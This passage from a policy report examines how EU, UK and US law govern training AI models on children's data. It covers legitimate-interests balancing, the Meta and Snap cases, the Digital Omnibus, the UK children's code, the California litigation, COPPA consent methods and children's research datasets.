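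A general chatbot needs an enormous amount of text, but it's hard to see why it needs this forum's, since the company could probably leave the forum out and lose very little. The company would have a better argument for using the forum if it were building a tool to recognise distress in teenagers' messages, because adults write differently. But such a tool needs far less data than a general chatbot, so the developer could recruit teenage volunteers and ask for their consent, as developers with a strong need for children's data often can.

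A company can exclude a forum for teenagers by its address, but it can't easily exclude a 15-year-old's posts on a football site. Whether software can identify children's data in a large dataset affects what the law can reasonably require and how much weight to give a company's promise to filter that data out.

#### Do the teenagers' interests override the company's?

The last condition requires a weighing of interests, and the words about children are part of that weighing. An argument just strong enough to justify using an adult's post may therefore not be strong enough for a child's. The words do not amount to a ban, since the regulation could have excluded children from this ground, as it excludes public authorities carrying out their tasks.

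The GDPR doesn't define "child". The ages in Article 8 determine who can consent to an online service, and nothing in the regulation suggests that a 16-year-old who can consent loses the extra weight given to children's interests in the legitimate-interests test. Ireland's Data Protection Act settles the question there by defining a child as anyone under 18, which matters because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

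Recital 38 explains the extra weight: children are less aware of the risks and of their rights. Specific protection should apply in particular when companies use children's data for marketing or to build profiles, or collect them through services offered directly to children. The recital does not mention training, since the regulation dates from 2016, but the words "in particular" leave room for other uses.

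Under the Board's guidelines, the balance depends on the effect on the person, her reasonable expectations, and any extra measures that reduce the harm. Training on one forum post among billions may have almost no effect on the girl who wrote it, but the effect could be serious if she names her school and describes being bullied, and the model memorises the post and later repeats it to a stranger.

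*Opinion 28/2024* lists what controllers should consider when assessing people's reasonable expectations, including whether the data were public, the context in which people shared them, how the model might be used later, and whether they know the data are online. A 13-year-old who asked strangers about exam stress in 2015 could not have expected a chatbot company to use her question, though one who posts today might have heard of AI training. The Board considers that a notice in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to create a reasonable expectation, and this must be even truer for 13-year-old readers.

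The company can improve its position with safeguards. The scraping guidelines suggest excluding some categories of data and some sources by default, collecting only freely accessible pages, pseudonymising or deleting data early, and limiting memorisation. In *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the law firm Reed Smith considers controllers much more likely to pass if they filter data, publish lists of the sites they scrape and offer opt-outs. Barnea Jaffa Lande, an Israeli firm, advises clients to consider minors' data specifically in their assessments.

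Opt-outs deserve less weight than they usually get when the data is about children. Article 21 gives anyone a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests. But the EDPB accepts that a scraper might not have to inform people individually if this would take disproportionate effort. A 14-year-old would then have to learn from somewhere else that a company she has never heard of holds her posts, and find and submit its objection form before training begins, which few adults manage to do.

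On these facts the company would probably fail the test, and probably as early as the necessity step, because it chose a source full of teenagers without needing it. A company that excluded such forums and filtered out accounts that appeared to belong to minors, but still ended up with some of their posts, would have a much better case. This is a judgement about the test, as no EU court has yet ruled on a chatbot trained mainly on teenagers' posts.

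Ireland's Data Protection Commission set a stricter general standard in *Fundamentals for a Child-Oriented Approach to Data Processing* (2021). It asks online services to ensure that their legitimate interests do not interfere, "at any level", with the best interests of the child. Taken literally, this would rule out relying on legitimate interests whenever the processing had any negative effect on the child. But the document is guidance, and Article 6(1)(f) itself still requires a balancing test.

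The Commission's newer *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes what the regulator learned from supervising AI products between 2021 and 2025, and discusses children separately from the general question of legal basis. Its definition of a legitimate-interests assessment includes children, so a company dealing with the Irish regulator should expect to explain how it weighed their interests. Much of this supervision is voluntary. Companies present a product before launch and the regulator recommends changes, which can prevent harm early but produces few public rulings for others to follow.

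### Meta's training on public posts

The best-known European case concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In June 2024 the company postponed a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator asked it to. That dispute led the regulator to request *Opinion 28/2024*. In April 2025 Meta said it would go ahead, relying on legitimate interests. It would use adults' public posts and comments and people's conversations with its AI assistant, but not private messages between friends and family or public data from the accounts of users under 18.

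The Irish regulator did not block the plan. In a statement on 21 May 2025, it noted that Meta had improved its notices and its objection form, given users more time to object, and added filtering and de-identification. It asked Meta to report later on how well these measures worked.

A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia urgently applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's training. The court rejected the application on 23 May, four days before the training was due to begin. It held that Meta had a legitimate purpose and that no less intrusive means would be equally effective, because training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably and completely anonymise.

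The court accepted that the training would involve sensitive data and data from third parties and minors, but found that Meta's interests prevailed because the company had substantially reduced the intrusion. Meta would use only public data that search engines could also find. It had announced the plan in 2024 and informed users through its apps. Users could object or make their posts private. The datasets would not contain direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. On sensitive data about third parties, the court relied on *GC and Others*, the search-engine judgment that the Board took up a year later.

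Meta excludes minors by account, so the court still had to consider them. The exclusion protects a 16-year-old who gave her real age, but not a 12-year-old who claimed to be 19 or a seven-year-old in her father's public photograph. The seven-year-old has no account, so the notice goes to her father, who can object. Her protection depends on him reading an app notification and thinking of her.

The ruling offers limited support to other developers. The court decided after a summary examination in urgent proceedings, without referring any question to the Court of Justice, so a full trial could end differently. Meta also knows the ages its users have declared and can message them, whereas a company that scrapes a forum can do neither. The EDPB's scraping guidelines cover only data from outside sources, so they do not settle whether a platform may train on its own users' posts. Consultation on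 the guidelines closed on 30 October 2026, according to the EDPB, and the final version may differ.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to settle part of this dispute by changing the GDPR. Its November 2025 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, included a new Article 88c on AI. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February working paper from the body where member state governments negotiate, contains the article in full. Under it, developers could process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests "where appropriate", unless another law required consent or the person's interests outweighed the developer's, particularly if that person was a child. Developers would also have to minimise data when selecting sources, provide more transparency and give people an "unconditional right to object".

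The words about children in Article 88c therefore repeated the existing balance in Article 6(1)(f) and did not create an exemption for children. The unconditional right to object would have been new. Under Article 21, a person who objects must give reasons relating to their particular situation, and the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds. Only objections to direct marketing are absolute. With an unconditional right, a parent could have had a child's data removed from training without having to justify the objection.

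Governments changed their minds several times. In April they opposed the new article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had favoured it if safeguards were included, Agence Europe also reported. The idea returned in a compromise text of 21 May, and *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) lists it among the main additions. In that text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a new recital kept the reference to children but no longer mentioned an unconditional right to object.

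Ireland took over the negotiations in July, and a leaked draft of a new Article 88bis drew protests in September. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, says the Irish draft removes "an exclusion for children" along with protections on minimisation, transparency and objection. The claim about children overstates the loss, because the Commission had not proposed an exclusion. ETUCE also concedes that the draft formally leaves the words about children in Article 6(1)(f) unchanged.

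The unions argue more persuasively that if the GDPR names AI development as a legitimate interest, regulators and courts would presume it has great social value, which would tilt the balance against pupils. They also fear that education companies would reuse schoolwork far beyond the purpose for which schools collected it. The purpose-limitation rule would still restrict such reuse, but a company could argue that improving an educational product is compatible with the original purpose.

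The governments agreed their position on 21 October. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the approved Article 88bis allows processing personal data to develop and operate AI under Article 6(1)(f). The balancing test remains because it is part of that provision. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground.

Critics read the same article very differently. In *AI* (2026), noyb, the Austrian privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, calls it a "digital expropriation" that would make AI processing automatically lawful. It also objects that the safeguards only restate duties companies already have. The objection about safeguards is sound, and it identifies what children would lose compared with the Commission's proposal. The claim about automatic lawfulness is harder to reconcile with Cornelißen's account,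 because an article that refers to Article 6(1)(f) brings in its conditions, including the one about children. A company might still argue that the negotiators left children out of the new article on purpose. A single clear sentence about children would prevent that argument.

Supporters say the change would bring legal certainty and lower costs. Developers already rely on legitimate interests, but Cornelißen notes that this practice has been legally contested, and the new article would write it into law. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, who expects the wider package to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". The February working paper also contains a recital about uses that benefit the people concerned, such as detecting bias or making services more accessible. A speech recogniser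 that works for children with speech impairments would be a good example. But the current test already lets a developer count such benefits, so they are a better argument for legitimate interests as a legal ground than for a new article.

The package would also create an exception for special-category data in AI training. The Council of the EU's May text limits it to "incidental and residual" data that the developer tried to avoid collecting. A developer who finds such data must erase them or, if that is impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Under a recital, the exception should not cover sensitive data people type into an AI system once it is in use. If teenagers tell a chatbot about self-harm or their sexuality, the developer could not justify training on those messages by calling them incidental. Cornelißen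 describes a similarly narrow exception in the October position.

Accounts differ on how Germany voted. noyb writes that Germany supported the text, but Cornelißen, citing the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Cornelißen's account is more specific and gives Germany's main reason, which was weak protection of trade secrets rather than concern for children.

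None of this was law in early December 2026. The Council, Parliament and Commission can start negotiating only once Parliament has adopted a position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in October. Until the institutions agree, developers must apply the existing Articles 6 and 9.

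### The EU KIDS Act

The European Commission's separate *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would affect how much data teenagers create. It would restrict children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video-sharing platforms, replacing differing national rules with one age for the whole Union. The Commission also presents the proposal as protection from risky AI systems, but its summary contains no rule on training models with minors' data and no new legal ground for doing so.

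The proposal's age limit would therefore affect training indirectly. If fewer 13-year-olds had public accounts, developers would find fewer of their posts. The limit would not help a 16-year-old who posts publicly, or a younger child whose parents post about her.

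## What does the UK Age Appropriate Design Code require?

COPPA mainly requires a company to get a parent's permission. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code also requires it to design its service so that children have reasonable protection even if nobody in the family reads a notice or changes a setting. Parliament required the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, to write the code, and the current text, *Age appropriate design* (2022), sets out 15 standards. The ICO focuses on design because families often can't control how a service uses a child's data except by avoiding the service.

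Since September 2021, the ICO and the courts have had to take the code into account when they decide whether a service complies with the UK GDPR. The code is not a separate law, and the ICO can't fine a company merely for departing from it. But a company that ignores the code will struggle to show that it uses children's data fairly, and fines under the UK GDPR can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

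The code covers online services that under-18s are more likely than not to use, whether or not the company had children in mind. A general-purpose chatbot whose operator doesn't know its users' ages may fall outside COPPA, but it probably falls under the British code. So does a charity's reading app, if that kind of service is typically commercial. Counselling services are exempt. A developer who scrapes photographs of children but offers no service that children use is also outside the code, although the UK GDPR still applies.

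The code applies in addition to the rules on permission. A company still needs a legal ground for using a child's data, and if that ground is consent and the child is under 13, a parent must give it. A company that has a parent's consent can still fail to meet the code.

### An educational game and its play logs

Suppose a British company runs a maths game for children aged eight to eleven. Its play logs record every puzzle a child tries, her answers, how long she takes and when she quits. The company needs some of this to save her progress. It now wants to use two years of logs to train a recommender, a model that would choose each player's next puzzle.

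Engineers building a puzzle recommender for children must first decide what it should learn to predict. It could predict which puzzle is most likely to help a child master fractions, or which is most likely to keep the child playing. Under the code, the child's best interests must be a primary consideration. The company can still pursue a profit, but the ICO considers commercial interests unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy.

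Under the code's standard on detrimental use, companies should not use children's data in ways that have proved harmful to their wellbeing or that go against government advice. The UK's Chief Medical Officers have advised technology companies to take a precautionary approach and remove addictive features. The ICO concludes that features which use personal data to make it hard for children to stop using a service are likely to breach the GDPR's fairness principle. A recommender trained to maximise playing time would therefore be very hard to defend, but one trained on the same logs to improve learning could be acceptable.

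Before training, the company must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of how it will use the data, the risks to children and how it will reduce them. The assessment must cover the company's commercial interests, its checks for accuracy and bias, and any inferences about children, such as that a child is weak at fractions. The ICO expects larger companies to consult children or parents in most cases. It also wants companies to consider protections that work even if children never read the privacy information. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the ICO before it goes ahead.

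**Data minimisation.** A company should collect and keep only the minimum data it needs for the parts of the service in which a child is "actively and knowingly engaged". The ICO gives the example of a music service, where searching for tracks and receiving recommendations are separate elements that need different data. In a puzzle game, saving progress and recommending puzzles are also separate elements. If the game needs only a child's highest level to save her progress, the company should not keep two years of her answers to train a model.

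This is difficult in practice because the company has to train a recommender before any child can switch it on, so no child can be knowingly using the feature when the company collects the first training data. The company could recruit volunteer families, or start with puzzles in an order chosen by teachers and learn from the children who later turn recommendations on. Training on the logs of every past player would be much harder to justify.

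**Default settings and profiling.** Choosing puzzles from a child's past answers is profiling, so it should be off by default unless the company can show a compelling reason to have it on, taking account of children's best interests. The company must also protect children from any harmful effects of the profiling. It doesn't have to offer a setting for data that its core service needs, and it might argue that recommendations are part of that service. That would be plausible for a game sold as an adaptive tutor, but this game has worked for two years without recommendations, and the ICO has promised to examine such claims "very carefully".

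If a nine-year-old tries to turn recommendations on, the company should explain what will happen in a cartoon, video or audio clip, and tell her to leave the setting alone or ask an adult. Her tap is not valid consent, so the company would need her parent's consent or another legal ground, such as legitimate interests, which requires a balancing test.

Many children never change their settings, so the company would have far fewer logs. The logs might also come disproportionately from families who pay close attention to the game, and a recommender trained on them could work less well for everyone else. The company should test for this, but the risk does not justify switching profiling on for everyone.

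**Data sharing.** Another company might offer to buy the logs to train its own model. Under COPPA, the game company could sell them with a parent's separate consent. Under the code, it also needs a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests, and the ICO says selling children's data for commercial reuse is unlikely to qualify. The same standard can apply when a company shares data with another business in its group.

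### What the 2025 Act added

Parliament has since written part of the code's approach into the UK GDPR. Section 81 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, amends Article 25, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems. Providers of online services that children are likely to use must now take account of how best to protect and support children using the service, their need for extra protection for the reasons given in the GDPR's Recital 38, and their different needs at different ages. The Act calls these the "children's higher protection matters". The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *UK data protection* by the law firm CMS.

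A company that already follows the code has little more to do, which the ICO accepts, according to Slaughter and May's *Beyond the OSA/DSA*. The amendment matters more for companies that ignore the code, because they now risk breaching an express duty in the legislation. But a company can take the required matters into account and still decide to train a model on children's data. The duty applies only to data processing "in the course of providing" such a service, so it should cover the maths game's recommender, but probably not a developer who copies children's pictures from the web.

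The ICO has not yet revised the code to reflect the Act. It updated its other guidance on children's data on 15 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information*. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary, reports that revisions to the code should come later and that the government must lay them before Parliament. The standards therefore still date from 2020, before chatbots were in common use. *UK's Age Appropriate Design Code*, by the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, asks the ICO to address generative AI in its review. The ICO is also working on a statutory AI code that will include good practice on children's data, and that code could matter more for training.

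### Enforcement

In April 2023 the ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million, partly for using the data of children under 13 without parental consent. The ICO estimated that up to 1.4 million British children under 13 were using TikTok in 2020, although the company's minimum age was 13. The breaches took place between May 2018 and July 2020, before the code came into force, so the case did not test the code's design standards.

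In February 2023 Snap launched My AI, a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, for paying users of its messaging app Snapchat. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 made up about 35% of the chatbot's daily users in the first weeks. In October the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks, and threatened to stop it using British users' data for My AI until it did.

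The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) reports that Snap recorded in four successive impact assessments that a high risk to teenagers remained even after its safeguards, which should have obliged it to consult the ICO before launch. Snap replied that it had meant to write "medium" and that nobody had noticed the error. The ICO remarked that such an important error had been repeated in a supposedly rigorous process, but accepted the explanation, which a senior executive supported in a signed statement.

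In its fifth assessment, submitted in November 2023, Snap set out what data went to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which supplied advertisements, and considered the risks to teenagers under each of the code's 15 standards. The ICO found this assessment adequate and closed the case in May 2024 without a fine or an order, calling the investigation "a warning shot for industry" (ICO, 2024).

The closure settled very little about training. The ICO decided that Snap had an adequate assessment by 22 November 2023, nearly nine months after launch, and had not broken the duty to consult. It made no finding on Snap's legal grounds for using the data, or on whether Snap could keep most conversations for as long as a user's account existed, unless the user deleted them. Snap listed "improving the service" among its purposes, but the ICO did not rule on whether Snap could use teenagers' chats for that purpose.

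In March 2025 the ICO opened investigations into TikTok, Reddit and the image-sharing site Imgur. The TikTok investigation is the most relevant to the maths game, because it concerns how the company uses 13- to 17-year-olds' data to recommend videos. The other two investigations ended in February 2026, when the ICO fined Imgur's owner, MediaLab, about £250,000 and Reddit £14.47 million. Both cases concerned weak age checks, the use of under-13s' data without a valid legal ground, and missing impact assessments. Reddit has licensed its users' posts to AI developers since 2024, so training sets may include posts by children whose data Reddit had no right to use.

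The ICO has also persuaded companies to make changes without fining them. Its *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025) estimates that improvements made between April 2024 and October 2025 affected more than three million child users. This figure counts the children on services that changed, but doesn't measure how much they benefited. 5Rights Foundation's *Five years of the Children's Code* calls for more enforcement, and for the ICO to state what it has told companies to change and whether they have done so.

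### Does the code force companies to check everyone's age?

Some critics feared that the code would lead websites to demand proof of age from all their users. After consulting on a draft, the ICO clarified that checks should be proportionate to the risk, as its *15 ways you can protect children online* explains. A company can also avoid checking ages by applying the standards to everyone. This would be easy for the maths game, but a social network would have to switch off personalised feeds for adults until they asked for them.

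Applying the standards to everyone doesn't solve the problem in the Reddit case either, because a service that relies on consent needs a parent's consent for users under 13, however private its default settings are. The Information Commissioner has said that asking users to declare their own age is not good enough, according to Mondaq's *ICO continues to show teeth when it comes to protecting children's data*. Services are therefore under more pressure to check ages than the code's flexible wording suggests.

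### Speech, vagueness and the California case

California adopted a similar law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, in 2022. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the Act took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. NetChoice calls the Act a "Speech Code" in a statement reproduced in MLex's *NetChoice calls appeals court decision on Calif. kids' code 'a major victory'* (2026). The courts have so far accepted only part of its argument.

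In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order blocking the impact assessments in California's Act, which required companies to report on risks including children's exposure to harmful content. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because companies would have to give opinions about speech. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* welcomed the ruling but noted that privacy rules that don't depend on content are often constitutional.

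The Ninth Circuit ruled again on 12 March 2026, in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). NetChoice had challenged the Act as a whole rather than its effect on particular companies, so it had to show that the Act's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its legitimate ones. It had concentrated on companies that publish content, although the Act could also cover ride-hailing and ticketing services. The court lifted the order blocking the entire Act and the separate block on age estimation. It pointed out that companies could avoid estimating ages by giving all users the protections meant for children.

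However, the court kept the block on the four provisions that matter most for training, which restrict harmful uses of a child's data, profiling by default, unnecessary collection or sharing, and reuse for a new purpose. The lower court had already found NetChoice's free speech challenge to these provisions unlikely to succeed, but the block stayed because the provisions were vague. California had not explained whether a "materially detrimental" use included one that caused lost sleep or hurt feelings. Judges can apply a "best interests" test in a custody case because they hear evidence about one child, but a company would have to apply it to millions of children at once.

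The British code uses similar language, so the objection about vagueness applies to it too. The ICO can reply that it explains each standard at length and refers companies to outside sources, such as the Chief Medical Officers' advice, on what counts as detrimental. The ICO is also more likely to give a company time to correct a mistake if it has documented its reasons. This answers the objection fairly well for a game that keeps children up late, but companies get less guidance on subtler effects, such as a recommender that steers weaker pupils towards easy puzzles.

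In three of California's four provisions, the words "best interests" appear only in an exception. For example, the ban on reusing data for a new purpose doesn't apply if a company has a compelling reason to believe that the reuse is in children's best interests. Legislators could make that ban clearer by removing the exception, but this would also prevent reuse that helps children. Ariel Fox Johnson, who filed a brief supporting California for the non-profit Common Sense Media, sees the ruling as a possible guide for drafting future laws. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026) also points out that the court has largely rejected NetChoice's challenges to California's child safety laws.

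The March ruling was preliminary, and the case has returned to the lower court. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned that California might be unable to enforce the Act for some time. In August a judge refused to block a separate California law on addictive feeds. He held that personalised feeds for minors are a "mirror" of users' own interests rather than protected speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). If higher courts agree, American companies will find it harder to use the First Amendment to defend recommenders trained on children's behaviour.

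## How do parents and children give permission, and how well does it work?

An operator covered by COPPA usually needs verifiable parental consent before it trains a model on a child's data. Its method of getting consent must be reasonably designed, given available technology, to ensure that the person who agrees is the child's parent. The FTC notes in a 2026 policy statement on age checks that some services seek consent only for users they have identified as children, often by asking their age. If a child gives these services a false birth year, the parents therefore never receive a request.

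### Checking that an adult is the parent

The COPPA Rule lists accepted methods of obtaining parental consent but allows others that meet the same standard. Most operators keep to the listed ones as a precaution, according to *The State of Play* (2023), a review by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies.

| Method | What it shows | What the parent hands over | Main drawback |
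|---|---|---|---|
| Signed form, returned by post, fax or scan | Someone signed as the parent | Name and signature | It is slow, and a child can forge it |
| Payment card or account that notifies its holder of each transaction | Someone can use the account | Payment details | Some families have no account, and children can borrow cards |
| Phone or video call with trained staff | Someone persuaded the staff that they were the parent | Voice or image | Staff are expensive |
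| Identity document checked against a database | The document's details match a real record | Document details, which the company must then delete | Some parents have no such document |
| Knowledge questions | Someone knows facts that a child of 12 or under in the household could not easily find out | Answers about the parent's life | The company needs records about the parent |
| Face matched to an identity document | The person at the camera is the person on the document | A face image and a document, which the company must promptly delete | It collects the most sensitive data |
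| Email or text message with a further confirmation | Someone controls the address or number | Contact details | A child could be the one replying |

None of these methods proves that someone is a parent. A company can sometimes verify that a person is over 18 and claims to be the parent, but this doesn't establish that the claim is true (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026, *Age Assurance Online*). A babysitter or a 19-year-old brother would pass a face match as easily as the child's mother. A company could ask for a birth certificate, but it would then hold more data about both parent and child.

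A payment card does not reliably show even that its user is an adult. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a 2019 survey in which 17% of parents said their children, aged 4 to 19, had credit cards. Parents also told the think tank that children find wallets around the house and use the documents inside, and one parent called the whole process "privacy theater".

The stronger methods came from companies that applied to the FTC for approval. In 2013 the FTC accepted knowledge questions, proposed by a firm called Imperium. The questions must be multiple choice and vary from one parent to the next, with enough possible answers to make a correct guess unlikely. Two years later the FTC accepted face matching, proposed by Riyo Verified. Software first checks features of the parent's photo ID, such as its fonts and holograms. It then compares the portrait with a new photo from a phone or webcam, and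 a trained employee confirms the match. The company may not use the images for anything else, so it can't train a face recogniser on them.

Parents often give up before they finish giving consent. The toy maker LEGO reported "a significant dropout" when it asked for verified consent, and other companies said parents thought they were being billed when asked for card details. About 8.4 million American households had no bank account, according to an industry figure in the same review. Many of these complaints come from companies that would save money under looser rules. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which usually wants stricter rules, also objected that card checks expose parents to the privacy risks they want to spare their children.

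Until 2025, an operator that used the card method had to charge the parent something, even if it refunded the money. The FTC dropped this requirement, hoping more parents would use the method. An industry body that certifies companies' compliance with COPPA opposed the change because a charge on a statement alerts the cardholder. It reported that at most 11% of parents choose the card option when they know they will get the money back.

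There are few public figures on what verification costs a company. *More Than Just A Number* (2024), by an advocacy group for startups, estimates the cost of a related task, checking users' ages. In its example, a hypothetical coding tutor with 300,000 users would pay $50,000 to connect to an outside service and $1.50 per user, or $500,000 in all. Verifying parents for consent could cost less in total, because only children's parents need checking, but a video call surely costs more than $1.50.

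The text message method, which the FTC added in 2025, is much cheaper. A parent agrees by text, and the company then sends a confirmation or follows up by letter or phone. As with the older email method, the FTC allows this only if the operator does not disclose the child's data, because a child can impersonate a parent more easily by message. A reading app's company can therefore train its own speech recogniser after an exchange of texts, but it needs a stronger method before it gives the recordings to another developer for training. This restriction addresses the risk that recordings will spread, but not the risk that the company's own model will memorise a child's words and repeat them to other users.

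Some commenters wanted app stores and device makers to collect consent once for many apps. State attorneys general told the FTC that parents would then hand over identity data less often. The identity company Yoti warned that large platforms could use such a system to shut out rival consent services. A single check by an app store could establish who the parent is, but the parent would still need to learn what each app does with recordings before agreeing to it.

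### "Reasonable efforts" under the GDPR

Article 8 of the GDPR requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" to verify parental consent, but it doesn't list acceptable methods. Companies must take available technology into account, and the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent tie the effort to the risk. An email from the parent may be enough for low-risk processing, while riskier processing calls for more proof. For example, the Board suggests that a parent could make a bank transfer of one cent, with a note confirming that the account holder has parental responsibility. Companies should offer an alternative to parents without bank accounts.

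The GDPR is more flexible than the American approach but less predictable. A developer in Ohio can pick a consent method listed in the COPPA Rule, whereas a developer in Belgium has to judge how risky it is to train on children's voices and defend that judgement later. Under the GDPR, the company must also establish that the person giving consent has parental responsibility, which a separated parent or a grandparent with custody may find difficult to show online.

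According to the Board's guidelines on European law, a child who reaches the age of digital consent can confirm, change or withdraw what her parents agreed to, and the company must tell her that she can. If she does nothing, her parents' consent remains valid. Article 17 separately gives people the right to have data erased if an online service collected it from them as children. Under COPPA, the parent holds the rights to review and delete data.

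### What a company must tell the family

Consent to training is informed only if the parent knows what the company will do with the data. In an honest request, the reading app's company might tell the girl's father that it wants to keep her recordings for two years to train the software that detects reading mistakes, that a named firm will transcribe them, and that she can use the app whether or not he agrees. The company would also tell him that he can have the recordings deleted later, but that models already trained on them will stay in use.

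COPPA and the GDPR require most of this, though COPPA allows the retention period to appear only in the online notice, not in the one sent to the parent. Under the GDPR, the company must give the purposes, the recipients and the storage period when it collects the data. If the information is addressed to a child, it must be in language she can understand. The promise that the parent can refuse and keep the app probably goes further than COPPA requires for in-house training.

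The effect of withdrawing consent is the part that parents are least likely to understand. Article 7 of the GDPR requires a company to tell people, before they agree, that withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. Few parents would conclude from this that a model trained on their child's voice will remain on sale after they withdraw consent.

The later a parent withdraws consent for a child's voice recording, the less they can undo. On the first day, the company may have to delete only one audio file. After labelling, it must also delete the transcript and the labelling firm's copy. Once training is over, deletion keeps the recording out of the next model but does not change the current model's parameters. Removing the recording's influence from those parameters is a separate technical problem. If the company has published the recordings in a dataset, it can only ask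 everyone who downloaded them to delete their copies. Parents who are told about these stages have a reason to decide early.

### Permission in research datasets

University researchers usually ask for more permission than companies do. US federal research rules cover government-funded studies, and many universities apply them more widely. The rules normally require approval from an ethics board (an institutional review board) and a parent's permission. The child must also give her assent if the board considers her capable of it. Assent means active agreement, so not objecting doesn't count. COPPA does not require a child's own agreement at any age. Researchers must also tell families that they may refuse or stop at any time without penalty.

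Researchers and companies have used several datasets of this kind for machine learning.

| Dataset | Size | Children | Who agreed | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAYCam | 400 to 500 hours of head-camera video | Three, aged 6 to 32 months | Parents | Researchers with ethics-board approval |
| BabyView | More than 800 hours of head-camera video | 31, aged 6 to 30 months | Parents | Approved researchers |
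| MyST | About 400 hours of speech | 1,371 pupils, aged roughly 8 to 11 | Parents, normally with pupils' assent | Researchers free of charge, companies under a paid licence |
| Meta's Amateur Drawings | About 178,000 drawings | Unknown | Whoever uploaded the drawing | Anyone |

#### Infant head cameras

The SAYCam children wore the camera for one to two hours a week over about two years. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) reports 137 to 221 hours of video per child, and says that people transcribed about a quarter of one child's videos. All three mothers were psychologists who understood unusually well what they were agreeing to, so their permission is a poor guide to how an ordinary family would understand the same form.

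BabyView covers more families, but consent raises similar difficulties. A baby can't assent, although a parent can take off the camera when the baby fusses. The camera also records everyone nearby. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) uses software to pick out what adults said in 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 BabyView children. A visiting neighbour's conversation could end up in the same recordings.

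The uses of such data have also widened. Psychologists created these datasets to study how children learn, and *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) now uses BabyView to train two kinds of model, one that matches images to text and one that generates text about images. These models are still used to research how much a learner can get from a baby's experience. But a parent who agreed to a study of infant development may not have expected the data to train such models, and a consent form that mentions only "research" would not have told them.

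#### Classroom speech and drawings

*My Science Tutor (MyST)* (Pradhan, Cole and Ward, 2023) describes a collection of children's conversations with an animated science tutor. The pupils are old enough to assent, but a nine-year-old may find it hard to refuse when her teacher is in the room and her classmates have all agreed. Ethics boards can exempt research on ordinary teaching from some of the usual requirements. Companies can buy a licence to the collection, so the families' permission has to cover commercial products as well as university research.

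*A Method for Animating Children's Drawings of the Human Figure* (Smith et al., 2023) describes how Meta collected drawings through a website that animates pictures of people. Users could agree to let the company keep their uploads for research. The person who agreed was not necessarily the artist or the artist's parent, and the artist's age can't be determined from the file. These problems matter less for drawings than for recordings of voices or photos of faces, because a stick figure rarely identifies the child who drew it unless she signed it.

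#### Leaving a dataset

When a family withdraws from a study, US government guidance lets researchers keep and analyse the data they have already collected. Whether parents can have old recordings destroyed therefore depends largely on what the consent form promised. A promise to destroy them is easier to keep when access is controlled, because the managers of SAYCam, BabyView and MyST can find out who received copies. Meta, by contrast, has no practical way to recall a drawing that anyone could download.

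### What parents do when a service sets an age limit

The classic evidence on parents and COPPA is now dated. In *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age*, boyd, Hargittai and colleagues (2011) surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Facebook, like many services, avoided COPPA's requirements by banning children under 13 rather than asking their parents for consent. Even so, 55% of the parents of 12-year-olds said their child had an account. Among parents who knew their child had joined before 13, 68% had helped create the account.

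Of the parents who had helped an underage child join Facebook, 90% knew that it had a minimum age. But many misunderstood the limit's purpose. When the researchers asked why such limits existed, parents mentioned adult content and sexual predators, and only two mentioned privacy. boyd and colleagues conclude that COPPA undermines parental choice, because it leads companies to exclude children and leads parents to help them lie about their age.

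The study shows that when a company finds consent too expensive to collect, parents still make a decision, but without a notice about the child's data. The company then records the child as a teenager or an adult. Because Facebook never asked parents for consent, the study does not show that they would ignore a real request.

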